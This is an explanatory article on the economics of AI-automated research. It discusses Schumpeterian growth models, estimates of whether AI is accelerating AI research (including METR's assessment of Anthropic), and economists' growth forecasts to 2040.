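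A ceiling on research wouldn't prevent very fast growth if machines also made the goods. Growth would still be double-exponential, as it is when machines only produce goods and technology improves at a constant rate. But all of this acceleration would come from self-replicating capital, not the research loop.

Trammell and Korinek's reply to the ceiling argument is that better technology could raise the ceiling itself. Faster chips, better instruments and more accurate simulations all shorten experiments. With capital K doing the research, the equation becomes

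growth rate of A ∝ h(A) × f(K)

Growth then depends on how quickly h rises with technology. The table shows technology growth in three cases, assuming there are always enough machine researchers to reach the ceiling.

| Years | Fixed ceiling | Ceiling rises by 0.4 percentage points each time technology doubles | Ceiling rises by 40 percent each time technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
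| 50 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 150 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 34% |
| 206 | 1.0% | 3.3% | infinite |

The last two columns are almost the same for the first century, although growth becomes hyperbolic in only one of them. Trammell and Korinek say that today we can only speculate about the shape of h.

### Why faster innovation can weaken the incentive

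A company that invents a better product can earn monopoly profits until a rival invents an even better one. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction, and economists call growth models based on it Schumpeterian. In these models, research can slow because it is no longer profitable, even when there are plenty of researchers.

Aghion and colleagues set out the reasoning in an appendix to their chapter. An investor who owns an innovation should expect to earn as much from it as from any other investment:

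interest rate × value = yearly profit − chance of replacement × value

The last term is the expected loss from a rival's success. Solving for the value gives

value = yearly profit / (interest rate + chance of replacement)

Suppose an innovation earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. It is worth $200 million if nobody ever replaces it, $67 million if the chance of replacement is 10 percent a year, and $20 million if the chance is 45 percent.

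Investors start new research projects as long as an innovation is worth more than it costs to develop. But each new project makes it likelier that somebody will replace the existing products, which lowers the value of all innovations. Investment stops rising when value equals cost. This is the arbitrage condition, and it determines the pace of innovation:

chance of replacement = yearly profit / cost − interest rate

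If an innovation costs $50 million, the chance of making one is 15 percent a year. If each innovation also raises productivity by 10 percent, the economy grows by about 1.4 percent a year on average.

The amount of capital in the economy doesn't appear in this equation, so many Schumpeterian models can treat capital as the only input to research without predicting explosive growth. Economists call these "lab equipment" models, and in a sense they describe an economy that has already automated its research. As the economy gets richer, investors could afford far more research, but they don't fund it because the extra innovations wouldn't earn back their cost. Growth in these models stays constant as long as the cost of an innovation rises in line with the profit it brings.

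### Can partial automation slow growth?

Aghion and colleagues go further, describing how AI could reduce growth. In their model, innovation starts with a breakthrough, which is a by-product of people using the previous technology. Human researchers then have to develop a product that uses the breakthrough. AI speeds up breakthroughs but not product development, so each product faces a potential successor sooner. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as the wait for breakthroughs shrinks to nothing, people stop investing in human research and growth falls to zero.

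Their equations don't support this conclusion. In the model, the owner of the old product keeps earning profits until researchers finish the new one. If breakthroughs arrive instantly, only the second stage takes time, and the model becomes an ordinary Schumpeterian one in which research continues. Growth falls to zero only if the breakthrough itself ends the old product's profits, for example because customers stop buying it and wait for its successor.

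The table compares the two assumptions. The interest rate is 5 percent, each innovation raises productivity by 10 percent, and output is proportional to the square root of the labor used in production. If everyone did research, they would complete a new product every two years on average.

| Average wait for a breakthrough | Growth if old products earn profits until replaced | Growth if a breakthrough ends those profits |
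|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3.3 years | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 years | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 years | 1.9% | 0% |
| None | 2.3% | 0% |

In the middle column, faster breakthroughs weaken the incentive, and the share of people who do research during the second stage falls from 93 to 48 percent. But growth still rises because the economy spends less time waiting for breakthroughs. In the last column, AI helps at first but later does harm.

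Aghion and colleagues add that growth could become explosive again if machines could also do the second stage. They also argue that if faster breakthroughs cost money, people would stop paying for them before human research disappeared, because a breakthrough that nobody develops is worthless. They admit that this would not hold if AI made breakthroughs almost free. Trammell, who reviewed the chapter, noted that attempts to steal ideas could face bottlenecks too.

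### What if research becomes cheap, or somebody else pays?

The arbitrage condition applies only to research that has to make a profit. In the earlier example, a government that paid half the cost of each innovation would raise the chance of replacement from 15 to 35 percent a year. If it paid the whole cost, it could keep research going no matter how short the resulting monopolies were.

Stronger patents are a less reliable remedy. A patent that kept all rivals out for ten years would make an innovation more valuable but delay the next one by up to ten years. Making successors pay the company they replace would avoid the delay but make the next innovation more expensive. Some of the extra effort could also go into fighting over profits, and AI could presumably help a company's lawyers with this as well as helping its engineers. Trammell mentions a 2007 model by Elias Dinopoulos and Constantinos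 Syropoulos in which this fighting grows with the population and cancels the gain from having more researchers.

A company that dominates its market, by contrast, gains only the extra profit from an improvement. If it improves its product by 10 percent, its yearly profit might rise from $10 million to $11 million. The extra $1 million a year is worth $20 million at an interest rate of 5 percent, so the company would not pay $50 million for the improvement. But it keeps the gain when it improves the product again. Once an improvement costs less than $20 million, the company has a reason to innovate as fast as it can, because it no longer fears being replaced by a competitor.

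Cheaper research also speeds up innovation when rivals compete. The table applies the arbitrage condition to the same example, with the yearly profit fixed at $10 million and the interest rate at 5 percent.

| Cost of an innovation | Innovations per year | Average time before replacement | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.15 | 6.7 years | 1.4% |
| $25 million | 0.35 | 2.9 years | 3.3% |
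| $10 million | 0.95 | 13 months | 9% |
| $5 million | 1.95 | 6 months | 19% |

Creative destruction limits growth only while research is expensive relative to the profits it brings. Machine researchers could make research much cheaper, but Aghion and colleagues warn that AI may also speed up imitation. If copying cut the yearly profit from $10 million to $1 million while the cost of an innovation fell from $50 million to $5 million, the pace of innovation would not change.

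### When extra researchers work on extra products

Competition can also absorb new researchers by spreading them over more products. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each. If the number of researchers doubles and companies launch another 100 products, each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before. In these models, inventors create new products because they need a monopoly to recover their costs. Consumers benefit once from the wider choice, but growth doesn't speed up permanently. Machine researchers could be spread over more products in the same way.

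Bloom and colleagues challenged this theory by showing that even individual products need ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, answer that new products replace those that are hard to improve. For example, when engineers had few ways left to improve film cameras, digital cameras gave them new things to work on. In their model, new companies do the research that creates such products, and existing companies improve them until they run out of ideas. They cite evidence that the number of US firms has grown in line with the population, while research workers per firm have stayed roughly stable.

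In an illustrative calculation for the United States, a 10 percent subsidy for development raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point. A 10 percent subsidy for research on new products lowers it by about 0.43 points, because more companies enter the market, profits fall, and existing companies spend less on development. Subsidizing both equally has no effect on long-run growth.

The model does not include AI, but its formula suggests how AI might affect growth. If AI halved the cost of both activities, growth would stay at 2 percent. If it halved only the cost of development, growth would rise to about 6.4 percent, provided products could improve that fast. So the gain from automation would depend on which kind of research became cheaper.

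Trammell objects that these theories imply an absurd amount of waste. If ten researchers per product can sustain steady growth, then putting the same 1,000 researchers on ten products, with a hundred on each, should make those products improve much faster. In almost all such models, an economy that narrowed its range of products quickly enough could reach infinite GDP in an arbitrarily short time. Any country, or even a single firm, could have tried this. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would benefit people as much as a hundredfold increase in output.

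The theory can avoid this result if extra researchers add very little to the improvement of any one product. Young's model assumes this. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues set a maximum rate of improvement after Trammell and Charles Jones pointed out the problem. The argument from product variety therefore depends on some version of the argument about parallel work. The 2026 paper on inefficiency calls such severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable" and concludes that product variety is probably not the main reason growth has failed to rise with population.

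If the theory is right after all, Trammell sees two possibilities. The first is that there is a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a product. No team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes, for example. With such a limit, even full automation would lead at best to double-exponential growth. The second is that economies have wasted most of their research on needless variety. In that case, AI researchers that coordinated well enough to avoid the waste could produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago and could not build anything themselves.

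Trammell finds this second possibility much less plausible. Trammell's best guess is that the growing difficulty of finding ideas explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher.

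## Is AI already speeding up research enough to sustain itself?

AI companies use their own models heavily in research, so a self-sustaining loop of machine research would probably appear there first. By late 2026, AI had sped up their work considerably. According to the most careful published estimate, however, the loop is still too weak to keep accelerating without more people and chips. That estimate is rough, and one plausible change to its inputs reverses the result.

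### A test with three factors

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if AI companies hired no more people and bought no more chips. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly. Their condition is

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

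Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining the results of many benchmarks. When a company doubles the computing it uses to train a model, the score rises by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect, because the company then gets twice as much out of the same chips. Their formula uses logarithms, so this gain per doubling becomes a third factor of 6.5.

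They set the return to research at one. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and the number of researchers and the computing available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. The condition is then

1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

The response must exceed 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. At 15 percent per point, the 4.5 points gained from doubling algorithmic efficiency would double research effort. With a return of one, that is just enough for the next doubling to take the same amount of time.

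The actual response seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In early 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

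To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become almost twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

### How firm is the result?

Each of the three factors is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the return to research depends directly on which is right. The table repeats their calculation for four of these estimates, with everything else unchanged.

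| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The tenfold estimate covers all stages of training, while the threefold estimate covers only the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. If the tenfold estimate is right, the loop is already above the threshold.

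Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues leave this computing out because no company has published how much of its research budget goes to it.

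The factor of 6.5 is based on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at any scale. But most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from algorithms that work best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such algorithms because their training runs kept growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds.

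The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore expect the response to rise, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### How much faster do researchers work?

The response of research effort is the hardest factor to measure, because people judge their own productivity poorly. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose the tasks on which experienced software developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

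That result is now out of date. METR (2026) tried to update the trial, but selection bias made the comparison unreliable. The new data left out many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, as well as some of the most active AI users. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on AI's true effect.

Surveys give higher figures. In early 2026, technical workers told METR that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. However, METR (2026) found that another internal Anthropic survey, on how staff used a model, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

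Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, avoids self-reports by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If AI helps only with coding, and coding and other work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, then

gain in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their output has risen 8^0.5 = 2.8-fold.

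The same eightfold increase in code shows that coding and other research work aren't perfect complements. If every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, instant coding would free only the half of researchers' time that coding used to take, so they could write at most twice as much code. To write eight times as much, they must be using code in place of some of that other work. Kwa infers that the elasticity of substitution is at least one half, the value Benjamin Jones assumed for research tasks in general.

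AI may also write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may now write programs of little value. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for this extra code lowers the gain to roughly twofold. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5-fold.

Research as a whole speeds up less than researchers' own work, because it also depends on computing. Kwa cites a formula in which researchers' work has an exponent of 0.55 and computing has an exponent of 0.45. Under this formula, a 2.5-fold gain for researchers makes research only 1.7 times as fast. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported raises research effort 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point on the index instead of 9 percent.

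### Anthropic's progress has about doubled

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which was based on much better access. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The assessment concludes that the company is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

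The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of it.

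Has the loop passed the threshold, then? Not necessarily, because a weaker loop can also speed up progress. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, as long as staff and computing keep growing at their old rates,

long-run speed-up = 1 / (1 − product of the three factors)

A product of 0.5 would double the pace of progress, and the pace would then stay at that level. Their estimate of 0.56 would make progress 2.3 times as fast. METR's finding is therefore roughly what one would expect from a feedback loop that speeds up progress but can't keep accelerating it.

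The pace of research would also double at some point if the loop were above the threshold for sustaining itself, but it would then keep accelerating. If AI instead gave researchers a single large boost in productivity, the pace would later fall back as ideas got harder to find. Telling these cases apart would require measuring the pace again over the following year or two.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sees METR's finding as a sign of a much larger change in researchers' work. If algorithms and training computing used to contribute equally to progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra assumes a two- to threefold speed-up and that researchers and experimental computing matter equally, so researchers' output must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four-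 to ninefold. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that the gain in output is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

That would be three times the gain the staff reported in March. Research effort would have risen by more than 15 percent per point on the Epoch index only if the models had gained fewer than about seven points in those seven months. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing used for training grows four- to fivefold, the index would rise by about 17 points a year, or 10 in seven months. Even taken at face value, the staff's reports therefore imply a rise of only about 11 percent per point, and less if progress was twice as fast.

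Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models show a lasting change in the pace of progress. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Progress in the public models alone can look like a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

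*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Progress has been faster than many forecasters expected. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8 percent.

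AI companies are also spending more on chips, funded partly by rising revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic kept growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI kept growing three- to fourfold.

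### Good at experiments, weaker at judgment

Tests show that AI models are improving rapidly at tasks with checkable answers. METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be, in hours of work for skilled people, for models to complete it about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's January estimate was about 4.3 months, though the newer one includes harder tasks. The horizon for public models now reaches 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

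The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend look more impressive than it was, but it hardly affects the recent part, because the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

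Results on research judgment are mixed. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much better result for choosing experiments. AI models and 24 experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They chose which experiments to run and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

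If this carries over to the companies' own research, a laboratory could learn as much from fewer than half as many experiments, which would ease the shortage of computing power for them. But choosing the next experiment on a given problem is easier to practice and score than deciding which problem deserves a year of work.

Running more AI doesn't always help either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People spent about $2,500 for each 1 percent speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

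### Better algorithms may not mean a faster economy

AI only has to be good at AI research to speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities used in AI research narrow capabilities, and those that raise output in the rest of the economy broad capabilities. Better algorithms could improve narrow capabilities much more than broad ones. Companies can train a model to write faster code because a computer can time how long the code takes to run. There is no similarly quick and reliable way to score how well a model negotiates a contract or runs a hospital ward.

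Progress in algorithms could therefore accelerate without accelerating output. If algorithms improve twice as fast but each improvement adds half as much to broad capabilities, those capabilities grow no faster than before. For them to accelerate too, the feedback loop must be strong enough to offset any decline in how much each improvement adds.

The low thresholds that Davidson and colleagues calculated assume that better software makes AI more productive in every sector. If the improvements help only AI research, the part of the loop that runs through the rest of the economy weakens. So far, there is little sign that AI is raising productivity across the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

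AI research may speed up unevenly. The parts of model training that AI can't improve limit the gain from improving the rest, and some parts have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

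Progress in narrow areas could also spread to others. An AI system that searches for better algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but think an acceleration confined to narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term.

### What has changed in other sciences?

The largest measured gains outside AI research are in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, 2026, and translated the proof into a computer-checkable form the next day. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of its AI agents took 24 days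 to translate the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages, into computer-checkable form.

These results show that research in a field can become much faster, but not that growth in technology has sped up, because few companies needed either proof to build something.

Software security is closer to practical use. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify the core of a single operating system, seL4. The comparison overstates the gain, since some of the new proofs cover only limited properties, such as the absence of memory errors for inputs up to a certain size. But the libraries are already in use, so improving them counts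 as technological progress.

In biology, discovery has sped up more visibly than its applications. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that nobody yet knew in early October what the system does. A researcher who trained in Copenhagen said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed.

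Counting discoveries or papers would therefore overstate AI's effect on technology, especially if papers by scientists who use AI lead to less follow-on work, as Hao and colleagues found. A better measure would be how many new drugs, materials or devices reach users each year, and at what cost.

For drugs, that evidence will take years to arrive. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, so even a large speed-up in finding drugs might not increase the number of approved treatments until about 2030.

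## How much extra growth do economists expect from automated research by 2040?

Economists' forecasts of how much AI will add to growth range from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points a year. In these forecasts, most of the extra growth comes from automated production. If we extend the most detailed forecast to 2040, faster research adds less than one point a year in the two milder scenarios and about three points in the extreme one. These figures are probably too low, because the forecast assumes improvements in AI instead of modeling them as a result of research.

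Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has made one of the lowest forecasts. According to *Eureka all day long*, he expects AI to raise global GDP by no more than 1 to 2 percent over a decade, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. He assumes that AI can do only about 5 percent of tasks more cheaply than workers. AI would have to cut the cost of those tasks by roughly 20 to 40 percent to raise GDP by that much.

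An estimate of this kind counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products that AI helps discover, such as drugs or batteries. This omission would hardly matter if AI made research only 2 percent faster, in line with its effect on other work, because technology growth would rise from 1 percent a year to just 1.02 percent. But if AI doubled the pace of research, technology would at first grow by an extra percentage point a year, which is at least five times Acemoglu's whole estimate.

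### Research in Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses different equations for production and research, which separates their effects. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) calls its authors Anthropic's economists. Korinek heads the company's research on transformative AI (Cole, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, 2026). Anthropic benefits commercially when people expect AI to be important, though finding a small effect from research does not serve that interest.

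The paper describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030 but doesn't assign them probabilities. Without AI, GDP grows 2 percent a year. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and makes work on them 35 percent more productive, raising GDP growth to 2.4 percent a year. In the substantial scenario, it affects 12 percent of tasks and makes work on them 57 percent more productive, raising growth to 5.4 percent. In the extreme scenario, it affects 30 percent of tasks and more than doubles productivity on them, raising growth to 15.4 percent.

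Korinek and colleagues assume that the country spends a certain share of GDP on research, rising from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI. If AI makes the economy 10 percent larger, research effort is therefore also 10 percent larger. Technology then follows the usual equation, with a λ of 1:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−2.86) × R

The exponent comes from converting Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 to different units. Here A measures how much technology raises workers' productivity, so β is multiplied by the labor share of 0.6, which gives 1.86. Research effort is measured in goods instead of researchers, which adds 1 because the same budget hires fewer people as wages rise. The return to research is therefore 1/2.86, or 0.35.

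In the extreme scenario, GDP and research effort are both 32 percent higher in 2030 than they would be without AI. If research effort stayed that much higher, technology would eventually be about 10 percent more advanced. But most of this gain would take decades, and by 2030 technology is only 0.6 percent ahead.

The paper stops at 2030, partly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. The last row of the table extends the paper's research equation to 2040, assuming that AI keeps adding as much to GDP growth each year as it does in 2030.

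| Percentage points a year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra GDP growth in 2030 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Extra technology growth from research in 2030 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Extra technology growth from research in 2040 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Extra technology growth raises GDP growth by about the same amount, so research accounts for 5 percent or less of the extra GDP growth in 2030. By 2040, its share is about a sixth in the first two scenarios and almost a quarter in the extreme one, because a larger economy pays for more research each year.

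In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2040 would be five times as large as without AI, which is close to the most the model allows without robots. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, account for about 62 percent of employment. With the paper's elasticity of one half between tasks, AI that did all cognitive work but no physical work could raise output at most about sevenfold.

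The American public expects something close to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. Running the model on each person's answers gave a median growth rate of 5.3 percent for 2030. The median respondent expected AI to master six of eight listed tasks by then. If those are the six that respondents ranked as easiest, they include designing, running and writing up a publishable scientific study. But the model uses these answers only to calculate what share of ordinary production AI can do, and research benefits only because GDP rises.

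### What the small research effect leaves out

In these scenarios, AI helps research no more than it helps the rest of the economy. If research effort instead rose to ten times its normal level in 2030 and stayed at that multiple, technology would be 68 percent more advanced by 2040 than without AI under the equation above, an average gain of about five percentage points a year. Research effort that was only 32 percent higher for the same ten years would raise technology by 4 percent. Benjamin Jones's formula gives a roughly tenfold increase in research effort if machines ten times as productive as today's take over 80 percent of human research tasks.

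The gain also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5 and the return to research stayed at 0.35, the tenfold increase would raise technology by 30 percent instead of 68.

The model also has no feedback from research to AI, so better technology makes workers more productive but doesn't let AI take over more tasks or do them better. Korinek and colleagues set AI's abilities separately for each scenario, and they say these assumptions can be thought of as already including any gains from AI improving itself. They therefore consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

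The assumptions about AI could already include much of the effect of automated research. Growth in the extreme scenario is 10 points higher than in the substantial one. If that difference came entirely from AI improving itself, machine research would account for about 10 of the 13.4 extra points, not 0.35. The true figure would be lower, because the extreme scenario also assumes that firms adopt AI more widely. But research's share of the extra growth depends heavily on whether better AI counts as a result of research.

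This also explains how Korinek can endorse an estimate of such a small effect and still expect that automated research could transform growth. Cole quotes Korinek as saying that fully automating AI research could lead to a "significant growth explosion" within as little as three years. Korinek was referring to his work with Davidson and colleagues on software and chips, which includes the six-year simulation.

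Fast growth doesn't require such a loop, however. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek 2024) describes scenarios, developed by Korinek and Suh, in which automation and capital accumulation increase output more than tenfold in 20 years, or at least 12 percent a year on average.

Research's contribution to growth is harder to isolate in GATE, the 2025 Epoch AI model that Potlogea and Ho described. GATE simulates investment in chips, progress in AI, automation and general innovation together, and each affects the others, so the surges in growth it projects can't be attributed to research alone. Estimating research's contribution would require running the model twice, once with the pace of research held at its normal path.

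### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

People who work in AI often expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas recommend thinking first about how much people's incomes will rise. If incomes double in 15 years, growth averages 4.7 percent a year, which would already be very fast. At 16.6 percent a year, incomes rise tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

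They don't claim that growth of this kind is impossible. A standard textbook model produces it easily once machines can replace workers. But they argue that growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years needs five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI produces, instead of shifting their spending to those that still need people or scarce materials.
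- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

If all five were independent and each had a 60 percent chance, they would all happen only 8 percent of the time. But they are not independent, because machine researchers could develop better robots, which would speed up automation elsewhere, and could find substitutes for scarce materials.

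The fifth condition also isn't strictly necessary. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth even though general technology advances only slightly faster than usual. In the AK model, machines that produce output equal to their own value each year let the economy grow by 20 percent a year without any technological progress. Moll and Imas's first two conditions are better supported, because growth in those examples would be much slower if AI spread slowly or if people spent most of their money on things it couldn't make.

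Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* supports cautious forecasts by pointing out that people still have to choose which hypothesis a computer should test. Because of such weak links, even a spectacular advance can add little to GDP. If AI became infinitely productive at work that accounts for 10 percent of output, and the elasticity of substitution with everything else were one half, output would rise by only 11 percent as long as nothing else changed. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth by 2040 is still close to 2 percent in the slower scenario but approaches 10 percent in the faster one.

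Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, not a forecast or a maximum, and they don't say how much of it comes from research. The equation from the Anthropic scenarios gives a rough estimate. If GDP grew by 4.5 percent a year from 2026, the larger research budget would add about half a percentage point to technology growth by 2040. Automated production would have to supply most of the remaining two points of extra growth.

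Moll has also bet money against explosive growth, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). William MacAskill, a philosopher who coauthored the Forethought estimates, and two others staked $60,000 that US GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side may need a higher chance to find the bet worthwhile, because an extra dollar would be worth less to them after a boom had made them richer. They would win under Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP per person grows by about 16 percent a year.

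### Does most of the value come from broad automation?

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of AI's economic benefits won't come from research, either before or after AI outperforms people at all relevant tasks.

Their evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research paid for by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of labor and capital used, grew by about 0.8 percent a year, and output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent. Private research therefore accounted for about a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity and a tenth of the growth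 in output per hour.

The table shows how much a faster pace of research would initially add to productivity growth, before ideas get harder to find. The second column uses the estimate for private research. The third shows the effect if all growth in total factor productivity comes from research that AI could speed up.

| Pace of research | Extra growth if research adds 0.2 points today | Extra growth if research adds 0.8 points today |
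|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 times as fast | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
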